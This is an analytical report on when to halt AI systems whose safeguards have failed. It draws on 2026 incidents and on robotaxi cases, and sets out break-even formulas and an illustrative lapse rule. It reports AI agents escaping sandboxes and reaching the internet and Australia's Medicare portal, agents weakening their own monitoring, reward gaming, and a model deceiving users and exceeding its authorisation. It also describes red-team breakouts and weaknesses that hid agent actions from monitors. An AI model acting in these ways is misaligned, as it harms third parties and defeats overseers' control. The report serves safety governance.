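Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and halted higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with their tools and scoring) for several weeks. Before resuming its own evaluations, Anthropic installed a classifier that detects attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than OpenAI's 30-minute rule for staff because the block doesn't wait for anyone to read the alert.

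To resume work, outside testers had to agree to verify the isolation before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable in principle. Prompts must also state the limits as instructions, such as an order not to use the internet, because earlier prompts had contained a factual claim that turned out to be false. These conditions address the causes of the July incidents, and an outsider could check most of them.

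By 31 August most of the training had resumed, though some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review and others for an updated classifier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the news the next day. Since the pause had lasted several weeks and was mostly over, it must have begun before 19 August, when Axios reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic may have meant only a pause as broad as OpenAI's, but readers that day could not have known that it had paused any training.

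Anthropic had stopped parts of its training before. In February it discarded three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, after signs that the model was gaming its rewards, and resumed from a version saved before the behaviour appeared. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments for faults and required a new certificate for each repaired one before it could enter another run. But human reviewers had dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for too long. On-call staff at OpenAI made a similar mistake on 27 June, when they decided that a valid alarm didn't matter.

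### OpenAI's September stop

Detection was far quicker in the DNS escape of 20 September than in July. Business Today reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and a person was reviewing it three minutes later. In July, the agents had been online for 12 days before OpenAI acted. But the September run still went on for more than two hours, which limited the value of the quick alert. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that users' images leaked because an agent had access to a public chatbot.

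OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, but OpenAI did not report this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the meantime, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents succeeded, finding unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, moving between systems and reaching the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown methods, and blocked internet access for the resumed training.

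The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the exercise found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. That leaves open routes that take more effort. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, which had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year, reported several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so outsiders largely have to take OpenAI's word that the restart was safe.

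Some of the press also remained unsure whether the pause had ended. InfoCom reported on 1 December that TechCrunch had asked OpenAI whether the pause was still going on, two months after the restart.

A week after the escape, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for separate reasons. The model deceived users more often than its predecessor and went beyond what they had authorised. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI says the model was not among those it had paused. No safeguard had failed, and the tests worked as OpenAI intended.

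### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 3 and 6 October, two OpenAI agents doing internal coding work weakened parts of the monitoring system meant to detect misbehaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. OpenAI disclosed the incidents on 20 October and did not rate either among its most severe. It did not say how soon its staff had noticed, or whether it had stopped any systems from running. Until staff noticed, no deadline or precaution for running with weakened safeguards could have applied, because nobody had declared a lapse.

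The first incident came two days after OpenAI restarted its frontier work with improved monitoring. OpenAI is making the monitoring harder for models to disable, and is testing whether its models tend to avoid oversight and look for reasons to justify it. It has no satisfying explanation yet, and until it does, an operator whose monitor stops reporting can't assume an ordinary fault is the cause.

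### The delay in telling Australia

OpenAI notified Australia on about 10 September, 84 days after one of its agents got into the country's Medicare portal. Poor detection accounts for the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew about the access for 30 days before the Australian government did.

OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic began contacting the organisations its models had broken into within three days. The review that uncovered the Australian breach was large, and The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Sorting through that many cases takes time, and a company may want to be sure before it alarms a government, but a short provisional warning would have let the portal's staff start checking their logs. OpenAI would have been about two weeks late under California's 15-day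 standard, though that standard probably would not have covered this breach.

Stopping an agent prevents further intrusions, but this urgency remains because a password the agent has already copied stays usable until its owner learns of the theft and changes it.

### Which stops followed a rule?

Only the slowdown of Astra clearly followed a rule written beforehand. Axios reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. Fortune (2026) describes the commitment more strongly, as a promise to pause development once a model reached the Critical threshold. Either way, the rule would have applied even if every safeguard at OpenAI had been working.

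The two-week training pause is harder to classify. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its September account, it wrote that the pause came after that incident and was meant to harden its training systems. Both the incident and the Astra finding probably contributed to the pause. The emergency stops of late July look like decisions made on the day.

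In the Fable case, the government relied on its general power over exports. Anthropic had to obey, but neither side had a written threshold for the severity of a bypass. Anthropic's halt in July and OpenAI's pause in September both appear to have been voluntary. Under its 30-minute rule, then a month old, OpenAI asks staff to pause only the activity behind a top-priority alert, so the rule could not have required an 11-day halt across the company's most capable models.

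Companies deciding on the day did sometimes choose to stop. Anthropic stopped every cyber evaluation within hours of seeing the first worrying transcripts. But this was two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed a similar failure, and OpenAI's own large stops came after Hugging Face had reported a break-in. By then caution was easy to justify. A written rule would have helped most on 27 June, when nobody outside had complained, the alert concerned machines inside the company, and stopping would have looked like an overreaction.

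### Perez's study of 1,213 incidents

Perez examined 1,213 of some 1,400 incidents of AI harm to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded the incidents under a protocol he had fixed in advance. They coded roughly 80%, or about 970 incidents, as having no stop.

Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the analysis found that people mostly lacked the legal or institutional power to stop systems causing informational, economic and societal harms. In cases involving physical harms or agents, they mostly lacked the technical means. For example, a website can delete a false article in seconds but may have no duty to do so. A regulator might have every power it needs to stop an agent but no single place to use it, because the agent's copies run on several companies' servers.

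The Fable case fits the technical finding. The government had the authority to bar foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate them from other users, so the order to bar them cut off everyone.

The 80% figure covers only incidents that did harm and became known. If an operator stops an agent before it hurts anyone, the event may never appear in a collection of harms. If, hypothetically, 1,000 such stops went unrecorded, adding them would lower the share of incidents without a stop from 80% to about 44%. No one knows the true number, but the bias probably makes stopping look rarer than it is.

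The coders also had to judge from written accounts whether someone *could* have stopped a system, even though no one did. Using models from two laboratories reduces the risk of shared errors, but both may still make the same guess when an account leaves out who had access to what. An incident of AI harm need not involve a failed safeguard, so the study can't show how often operators knowingly keep a system running after a safeguard fails.

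The two missing elements don't account for everything that went wrong in 2026. On 27 June OpenAI's staff apparently had the authority and the means to end the run, but judged that they didn't need to. Anthropic could have disconnected the test machines at any time from April onwards, but nobody there knew they were online. Both companies lacked or misread the evidence that justifies a stop, which Perez's theory of stopping does include. A regulator who gave every operator a legal duty to stop and a reliable switch would not have changed either outcome.

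## When is stopping more dangerous than running on?

Stopping an AI system can hurt people who rely on it, and it can leave a job in a worse state than if the system had finished. Running without a safeguard is also dangerous, and the risk adds up until the safeguard is repaired, so an operator has to compare the likely harm from stopping with the likely harm from continuing over the expected repair time.

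### The break-even repair time

Write r for the extra harm per hour of running without the safeguard, and T for the repair time in hours. Write S for the one-off harm of stopping, such as half-finished work, and q for the harm that each hour of outage does. Running on costs rT, which has the same form as the nuclear plants' formula for added risk. Stopping costs S + qT. The two are equal when

T = S ÷ (r − q).

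In an invented example, running on does 0.5 units of harm an hour (r), while stopping does 2 units at the outset (S) and 0.1 an hour after that (q). The two choices do equal harm, 2.5 units, if the repair takes 2 ÷ (0.5 − 0.1) = 5 hours. Running on does less harm if the repair takes one hour (0.5 units against 2.1), and stopping does less if it takes ten (3 against 5). If q were higher than r, stopping would do more harm however long the repair took.

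If the extra harm is ten times higher, at 5 an hour, the break-even time falls to 2 ÷ 4.9 = 0.41 hours, or about 24 minutes. Past outages may give a company some idea of S and q, but it will rarely know r for an AI system even to within a factor of ten. Someone who thinks the two values of r equally likely should use their average, 2.75, which gives a limit of about 45 minutes, much closer to the limit for the higher rate than to the limit for the lower one.

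The repair time is often a guess too, which is a good reason to set a deadline. If the company runs on for five hours and then stops, it will do at most 2 units more harm than if it had known the repair time from the start. If it keeps running because the repair always seems nearly finished, the extra harm has no limit.

### The minimal risk condition

Driverless cars are a useful test because a car that can't continue has to stop somewhere, usually among other people. The industry's standard vocabulary, SAE International's *J3016* (2021), calls the result a *minimal risk condition*. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) explains the term as where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, when a trip cannot or should not continue. The British standards body's *Minimal risk condition* (BSI, 2023) similarly describes a stable, stopped condition that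 follows a manoeuvre to reduce the risk of collision or other loss, for example after a mechanical breakdown.

The name "minimal risk condition" is misleading because, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the condition need not carry the least risk of the available options. SAE International intended its vocabulary to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", so a car can meet the definition while blocking a fire station. The industry was still sorting out its terms in December 2025, when SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) classified the ways such vehicles can be stopped.

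### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped in under two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

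According to Koopman, the car's software had classified the crash as a side impact. A camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software never recognised them. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. The car stopped after it detected a slipping wheel, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

The car had already stopped once, so the choice was between staying in the lane and moving to the kerb. Staying would have held up traffic for a while. Moving was dangerous if anyone lay under the car, and the software had just lost track of a pedestrian. Koopman recommends that after any detected collision the car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until the position of everyone nearby is unambiguous. He suggests that criticism of earlier incidents, when stranded Cruise cars had blocked streets, may have influenced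 the design, in which case an effort to make stops less harmful led to a much worse one.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and Krisher (2023) reported that the new software would keep them stationary in similar cases. Similarly, if an AI agent has instructions to tidy up before it exits, but the fault has also distorted its picture of its surroundings, tidying up may do more damage than stopping immediately.

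Cruise kept the rest of its fleet running after the crash, which its chief executive called an "extremely rare event". California suspended the company's permits on 24 October, after learning from another agency about the dragging. Koopman thinks Cruise should have taken the fleet off the road itself. The break-even formula supports him. Most passengers can find another ride, so an outage does little harm, and even a modest chance of a repeat would have justified stopping.

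### The Waymo stalls

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Some waited in the middle of intersections.

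The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, though it may have counted some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Robotaxis delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

One robotaxi waiting for a minute does almost no harm, so a rule applied to each car separately will always favour waiting. Hundreds of waiting cars do far more harm than their individual delays combined. Stanford CIS observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require freeing particular cars first. That is difficult for a company whose system handles each car independently.

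The queue for human help grows in the same way. Suppose remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour, but 900 arrive. After two hours, 600 requests are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait an hour. An AI company that plans to have people review its agents' work whenever a monitor fails could face the same backlog, because one failure may send every agent's work to the same few reviewers at once.

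The blackout also made stopping both more likely and more harmful. It knocked out traffic signals, disrupted mobile networks and gave the emergency services more to do. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire. An operator who estimates the harm of stopping from an ordinary day will badly underestimate it in such an emergency.

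In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) describe an alternative to a full stop, in which an onboard monitor checks whether the car still meets its safety requirements and passes control to a remote operator when it doesn't. The operator might slow the car as it passes an obstacle, then hand control back. The researchers tried this with parcel deliveries in a laboratory and on a test track. But the method needs a fast, reliable network, and San Francisco's had partly failed.

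Waymo eventually suspended service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It has since given the cars more information about power cuts so that they cross dark intersections "more decisively". This is probably an improvement, since the 7,000 crossings suggest that many of the requests for help were unnecessary. But the change also slightly raises the risk of a collision in exchange for fewer stalls, and outsiders can't check whether that trade is worthwhile. The SFCTA reports that at a hearing in March, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it has for each car.

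### Stopping an agent in mid-task

An agent is harder to stop cleanly than a car because its parts run in different places. Perez lists six points at which someone can halt it, and each leaves something behind:

- the model, though the agent's program may still carry out instructions already issued;
- the agent's connections to tools, though the program may retry or find another route;
- the server that runs the program, though someone can start the program again elsewhere;
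- the servers that run the model, though the program keeps going with its tool calls under way;
- the processors, which no law in force lets anyone halt while they are running a model;
- the power supply, though cutting it may corrupt the logs that investigators need.

None of these recalls a message or reverses a payment.

Stopping an agent slightly later often does less harm than stopping it immediately. Suppose that stopping it now does 2 units of harm because it is halfway through replacing a file, and that stopping it in six minutes, when it has finished, does 0.2. At the higher of the two invented rates of extra harm, 5 units an hour, the six minutes add 0.5 units of harm but avoid 1.8. Waiting does more harm than stopping now only if the rate exceeds about 18 units an hour. An agent that is copying passwords may well exceed that, so waiting is much more suitable when the monitor has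 crashed than when it has caught the agent misbehaving.

### Stopping only part of the service

A model that can only produce text can't delete a file. Perez points out that a model's request becomes an action only when the surrounding program carries it out, and that this program is ordinary software whose access somebody can revoke. An operator can therefore withdraw an agent's tools and leave the model answering questions. OpenAI's pause on tool-using research in July 2026 worked similarly.

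We can add this third option to the first invented example by assuming that withdrawing the tools does 0.5 units of one-off harm, and that the remaining danger and the lost work together do another 0.15 units an hour.

| Repair time | Run on | Withdraw tools | Stop fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 0.65 | 2.1 |
| 5 hours | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 48 hours | 24 | 7.7 | 6.8 |

Running on is now the best choice only when the repair takes less than about an hour and a half, and a full stop only when it takes more than 30 hours. For repairs in between, a partial stop does the least harm. That advantage disappears if the operator withdraws the wrong part. When a misuse filter fails, for example, the danger may be in the text itself, such as instructions for a weapon, and taking away the system's tools doesn't reduce that danger.

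Falling back to a weaker model is another partial stop. It works when the weaker model is safe enough without the missing safeguard, perhaps because it can't do the dangerous task. The model also has to be good enough for the work, and the monitor's settings have to suit it, or the switch may create a new lapse. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, its older models stayed available, so many customers had a fallback. Perez notes that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act lists a move to a backup system or an earlier version among the measures the government should consider requiring.

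A weaker model is less useful to people who need the strongest one. Cyber-defenders who used Mythos 5 lost access to it for about two weeks in June, while attackers who relied on other models were unaffected. For defenders, the harm from each hour of an outage includes whatever attackers achieve in that time.

### A minimum service without AI

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort patients' messages by urgency, and the operator stops it because a safeguard has failed. If nurses then read the messages in order of arrival, someone with chest pain may wait behind forty requests for repeat prescriptions. The urgent messages still get through if the hospital has a short list of warning signs and two people who know how to use it, though the other messages take longer.

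Perez wants the law to require such arrangements. During an AI interruption, hospitals, banks and utilities would have to provide a defined minimum service, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing, but they would not have to restore normal service. Rules for each sector would set the minimum, because an outage does more harm in some sectors than in others. The supervising authority would also need a plan, so that it could act without the systems it might order stopped.

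He finds no such duty in existing law. American rules for health records, the power grid and banks cover emergencies and recovery, but none requires an institution to be able to deliver its service without AI. In his example, an agent diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water, and halting the agent leaves the plants down for days. Large desalination outages do happen, as when a bacterial bloom shut most of Israel's capacity in early September 2026.

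A minimum service also lets the operator justify stopping sooner. If it cuts the one-off harm in the first example from 2 to 0.5, the break-even time falls from 5 hours to 1 hour and 15 minutes.

Meeting the minimum would be a considerable burden. Staff forget how to do work they no longer do, and a hospital that adopted AI because it was short of nurses may not have two to spare. This is a reason to set the minimum low, and perhaps to exempt services whose loss would only be inconvenient.

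Perez suggests delaying the point at which an agent's action becomes irreversible, as a cheaper way to reduce the harm from both running on and stopping. A bank could hold a transfer before settlement, and a company could keep deleted files recoverable for a day. An operator would then have longer to notice a lapse, and a sudden stop would do less permanent damage. He would exempt cases where the delay itself is dangerous.

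### Dependence as a reason to practise

An operator may argue that it can't stop because too many people depend on its service, and on the day that may be true. But if the harm from stopping excuses a company from doing so, the company gains by making its service hard to switch off. Its users are also exposed to every other cause of an outage, such as a fire in a data centre or a government order that takes effect within hours. The vetoed California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and Perez credits it as the first proposal to account for the harm that stopping can do. Considering that harm in advance is useful mainly if it leads someone to reduce it.

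Testing shutdowns would help with this. A company that switches its service to the fallback for an hour on a quiet Sunday learns roughly how much harm stopping would do and which customers have no alternative. The test will do some harm, but the company can choose the time and have people standing by.

Cruise had a written crash-response plan, but its staff abandoned it on the night of a crash because it was "too manually intensive". Koopman notes that the outside investigation does not mention staff practicing crisis responses, which he considers necessary if people are to carry them out properly. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller power cuts but failed in a large one, so a drill that stops five agents is weak evidence of what would happen when stopping five thousand.

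### False alarms

Suppose one session in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 99% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 sessions, it will raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in eleven is correct. These figures are invented too, but any accurate detector of a rare event has this problem.

If a genuine alarm means extra harm of 0.5 an hour, the expected extra harm after any one alarm is about 0.045 an hour. A full outage does 0.1 an hour, so stopping the whole service would be expected to do more harm than it prevented. Suspending only the flagged session for ten minutes while somebody checks it does very little harm and is usually the better response. The Waymo stalls show that the harm from such pauses can still add up if they all happen at once.

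Operators may also overcorrect and keep running when they should stop, because people already tend to carry on. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but pilots do so in only about 3% of such cases, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. An unexplained shutdown can also reveal a real problem. In 2017, investigators found malware in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant only because the malware had accidentally shut the plant down.

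A mistaken stop can last longer when a government orders it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. With the first set of invented numbers, the loss from a five-day outage would be 2 + (0.1 × 120) = 14 units. Faster review would reduce this loss, as would limiting the order to the dangerous function.

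Some false stops will be deliberate. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Anyone who wanted to disable a hospital's triage or a defender's tools could try the same trick. Perez therefore wants operators to use a mechanism that the agent can't alter to verify who is giving a stop command and whether that person has the authority to give it. The check will slightly delay a genuine stop, and it has to keep working when the network and the usual login service are down.

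## What would a complete rule for an AI system contain?

A complete rule would specify, for each safeguard, what happens in the first minutes after it fails, how long the system may run without it, and who can let normal operation resume. No published AI proposal covers all of this, but several contain compatible parts. Combining them into a rule for a coding-agent service requires inventing some numbers, because nobody has published real ones.

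### The parts that exist

Developers' safety policies mostly deal with the time before anything goes wrong. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares them with China's Emergency Response Law, which has four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The core of the policies corresponds to the first two phases, while a rule for lapsed safeguards belongs mainly to the last two. China's 2025 emergency guidelines for generative AI services cover all four phases. But they sort incidents into ten categories, which include cyberattacks and tampering with a model, so a monitor that simply crashed might not count as an incident.

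The constraints that Carlucci and colleagues derived come closer to a complete rule. Their three levels cover what must always hold, what to do when it doesn't, and how to recover if losses follow. The second level sets the limits on running with degraded safeguards, such as closer supervision and the duty to restore a lost shutdown control before risky work continues.

Under the third level, if an agent acted faster than its overseers could follow and did damage, the developer must halt it. Before restarting it, the developer must audit everything it did during the gap in oversight, repair the harm and change the design so that the gap can't recur. These duties apply only once losses have occurred, but the operator often can't tell whether there were any without reviewing what the agent did during the gap, so an audit should follow every lapse.

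Between halting and carrying on there are many intermediate steps. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, sort them into five kinds:

- restrictions on users, such as blocking some or admitting only an approved list;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts or tool calls per hour;
- limits on abilities or features, such as a shorter working memory or less freedom for the model to set its own sub-goals;
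- limits on use, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on outside tools;
- shutdown, which ranges from withdrawing the model to destroying it.

The right choice depends on the threat. In one invented case, a leaked model helps people break through another company's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping its service open for approved customers, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws its own model from everyone. A cap on prompts would have helped little, since attackers need only one set of instructions for a dangerous virus.

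The framework that O'Brien and colleagues propose doesn't work for models whose weights anyone can download. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) also notes that the framework's corrections need preset thresholds and continuous logging and monitoring. When the monitor has failed, the operator can't tell which users or agents to restrict and must use a measure that applies to everyone, such as a cap on all traffic.

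A safety case can show which safeguards need an entry in the rule, but only if it describes the current system. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers in established industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. Work on frontier AI, by contrast, has concentrated on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document is used only to rubber-stamp a decision.

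They also object to turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should change with the system. The engineer on duty still needs a specific time limit, but a company could base its table of limits on the safety case, as a reactor's limits are based on its safety analysis, and revise the table whenever it revised the case.

A complete rule would take from Perez the duties to maintain a working way to stop agents and to govern how they restart. Every firm that controls a point where someone could halt an agent would have to maintain the means to halt it there. The firms would agree on a binding plan before deployment. Voluntary cooperation is a weak substitute. When the Conficker computer worm spread from November 2008, containing it took antivirus companies, domain registries and internet service providers, and a participant recalled that the coalition couldn't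 force anyone to do anything. A coding-agent service has the same problem on a smaller scale if one company runs the agents' program and another runs the model.

Under his proposal, an emergency order to stop would state the reasons for it, the conditions for resuming, and who may certify that those conditions are met. It would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. This protects companies from staying shut down because the government has forgotten about them. Inside a company, the permission to run without a safeguard should expire, rather than the order to stop. Perez discusses a hardware version of this idea, in which processors stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorisation. As he notes, much then depends on who decides on the renewal and what evidence they see.

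### How long may the agents run without their monitor?

Suppose the service handles 20,000 agent runs an hour. One run in 10 million causes a serious incident, such as the loss of a customer's database, when the monitor is working, and one in 100,000 does when it isn't. The company accepts at most 0.1 expected incidents from a single lapse, or roughly a 10% chance of an incident.

Write n for the number of runs an hour, p₀ and p₁ for the chance of an incident per run with and without the monitor, and B for the budget. The time limit has the same form as a nuclear plant's risk-informed completion time:

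T = B ÷ [n × (p₁ − p₀)].

The lapse adds 20,000 × 0.0000099 = 0.198 expected incidents an hour, so the budget lasts 0.1 ÷ 0.198 hours, or about 30 minutes. If the company cuts traffic to 2,000 runs an hour, the budget lasts about five hours. This assumes the remaining runs are of average risk, and the company could make the budget last longer by suspending the riskiest runs first.

The weak point is p₁, the estimated rate without the monitor. If the true rate is one in 10,000, ten times the estimate, the 30 minutes shrink to three.

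A careful company would choose a limit that holds at the higher rate. If it takes two minutes to notice the failure and cut traffic to 2,000 runs an hour, those two minutes use two-thirds of the budget at the higher rate. The remaining third lasts ten minutes, so the limit is ten minutes from the cut. If the original estimate was right, the whole lapse uses only about a tenth of the budget.

Ten minutes is long enough to restart a crashed program, but often too short to find out why it crashed. The company could allow one extension, to four hours in total, which fits the budget at the original estimate. At the higher rate, the company should expect nearly one incident in that time, so whoever signs the extension needs a good reason to believe the original estimate.

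A budget for each lapse also needs a yearly cap. At these rates, normal operation produces 17 or 18 serious incidents a year, which few customers would accept. Monthly lapses that each used their whole budget would add 1.2 a year, and weekly lapses would add about five.

### An illustrative rule

In the table, the safety officer is a staff member who is always on call, does not report to the product team and can stop the service alone. The time limits in every row but the first are judgements, like the round numbers that airlines use.

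| Condition | Immediate action | Compensating measure | Time limit | Forced stop | Restart conditions | Who signs the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor goes silent or misses a planted test | Cut traffic to 2,000 runs an hour within two minutes | Short list of permitted commands; a person approves changes to live systems | 10 minutes; 4 hours in total if the safety officer signs | Suspend every session | Monitor catches recorded bad sessions; audit of the gap finished | Safety officer |
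| Agent reaches something outside its sandbox | Cut its network access, then suspend it and similar agents | None | None | At once | Route closed, passwords changed, escape replayed and caught | Safety officer and head of security |
| Shutdown control fails a test | Withdraw access to live systems | Engineer ready to cut the network by hand | None for live systems; 1 hour for work on test copies | Cut the network and revoke passwords | Control stops a test agent and everything it started | Safety officer |
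| No reviewer free within five minutes | Hold every change that needs approval | Agents continue on test copies | 4 hours | Suspend the waiting sessions | Reviewers have cleared the queue | Head of review |
| New model in use, safety case not updated | Send new work to the previous model | Monitor settings that suit the previous model | None for the new model | Withdraw the new model | Monitor tested on the new model; safety case revised | Safety officer and head of product |
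| Two safeguards out, or a lapse not listed here | Suspend every session | None | None | At once | Every safeguard passes its test | Safety officer and an outside assessor |

Human review is a small part of the compensating measures because people can't check enough runs to replace the monitor. In the composite developer that Carlucci and colleagues describe, a small team reads tens of sessions a week, while even the reduced service starts 2,000 runs an hour. People could instead approve only the runs that need to change a live system. If those are 1% of the total, there would be 20 an hour, which one or two people might manage.

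The reviewers should also read an agent's code before its explanation. When they get both together, the explanation shapes what they expect to find, and they tend to confirm the agent's stated purpose instead of judging the code for themselves. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to affect even careful reviewers with plenty of time.

After a ten-minute lapse, the audit for the restart has to cover about 1,000 runs, with 667 from the two minutes at full traffic and 333 from the rest. The repaired monitor can scan the logs first and pass suspicious sessions to people. Before starting repairs, staff should copy the logs somewhere the agents can't alter them. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts preserving evidence first so that nobody settles on a convenient explanation too soon. Code that the agents wrote during the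 lapse also needs attention, because it stays in the codebase after the monitor comes back. Another of Carlucci and colleagues' constraints requires the developer to flag such code and keep it from spreading until somebody has checked it.

More people should have the power to stop the service than to restart it. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to halt it. COVID-19 vaccine trials were also easier to pause than to restart. Either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial when a participant fell ill. The board then investigated and advised whether to restart, stay stopped or start slowly with more tests, and regulators reviewed its advice. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. That process would be far too slow for a crashed monitor, but having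 someone outside the company judge the restart suits the last row of the table.

### Nobody knows the failure rates

The calculation needs two rates that no AI company has published. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain why such figures are hard to establish in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Engineers of critical computer systems typically have to justify a claim of less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone can't show that, so they also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a large AI model.

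The rate of serious incidents is easier to test without the monitor than with it, because it is higher. If a serious incident happens once in N runs, there is about a 5% chance of seeing none in 3N runs. To show with 95% confidence that the monitored rate is below one in 10 million, the company would need 30 million runs without a serious incident, or about two months of full traffic. Showing that the unmonitored rate is below one in 100,000 would take only 300,000 such runs, or 15 hours of full traffic. The company could do these runs in a sealed copy of its systems with the monitor switched off. The test would very likely reveal a tenfold error, because a true rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 30 incidents.

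However, an agent may behave better in a test it recognises, and the count starts again with each new model. A company that can't defend any upper limit on p₁ should therefore set the time limit to zero and stop the system whenever the monitor stops. This default makes the company bear the consequences of its own ignorance, which it is best placed to reduce. It will also stop some services that were safe.

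Carlucci and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring developers to report how much agent activity they monitor, how long they take to intervene after an alert, and the number and age of the exceptions they have granted to their rules. The public would see totals, and an auditor would get the full data in confidence. A few years of these reports would at least show how often monitors fail and how long repairs take.

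### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose the monitor and the sandbox are each down for one hour in 1,000. If they fail independently, both are down for one hour in a million, or about one hour a century. If a tenth of the monitor's outages have a cause that also disables the sandbox, both are down for about one hour in 10,000, or nearly an hour a year. A rule that relies on the sandbox during monitor outages would then fail about a hundred times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

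AI agents add a shared cause of failure that a reactor doesn't have. They write code, tests and documentation that later checks use to decide what is normal. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that any systematic bias in the agents' work could gradually enter the tests meant to catch it. Planted tests for the monitor should therefore come from people, or at least from an unrelated model.

The best response is to test the remaining safeguards as soon as one fails, and to keep at least one that shares as little as possible with the others. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI with simpler guards, ending in conventional software that engineers can check thoroughly. The short list of permitted commands in the table is one such guard. It can block an instruction to delete a database, but it can't detect a security hole in permitted code. It therefore reduces the harm during a lapse but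 doesn't replace the monitor.

Bloomfield and Rushby also observe that many accidents in complex systems come from unexpected interactions between parts that are all working correctly. A list of broken parts would miss these interactions. The last row of the table covers them only if somebody notices that something is wrong.

### When an agent caused the lapse

Unlike a reactor's diesel generator, an AI monitor might fail because an agent interfered with it, as two OpenAI agents did in October 2026. Carlucci and colleagues' composite developer has agents that can read the code of their own safeguards and could try to change it.

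Even a small chance that an agent caused the outage matters. At the original estimate, a lapse that lasts ten minutes after the traffic cut adds about 0.01 expected incidents. If an agent causes one outage in 100 and then does serious harm before the deadline, that adds another 0.01 and doubles the risk. If it is one outage in ten, it uses up the whole budget. The rule should therefore allow no time when there are signs that an agent touched the monitor, and the safety officer should not sign an extension until staff have found another cause.

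An agent can disable its own monitor without meaning any harm. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) expect that AI systems would still malfunction occasionally even if researchers solved the problem of aligning them with human intentions. They advise developers to give a system only the permissions its task requires, and a coding agent rarely needs permission to change its own monitor. Withholding that permission is probably the easiest protection here, because an agent without it can't disable the monitor by a simple mistake.

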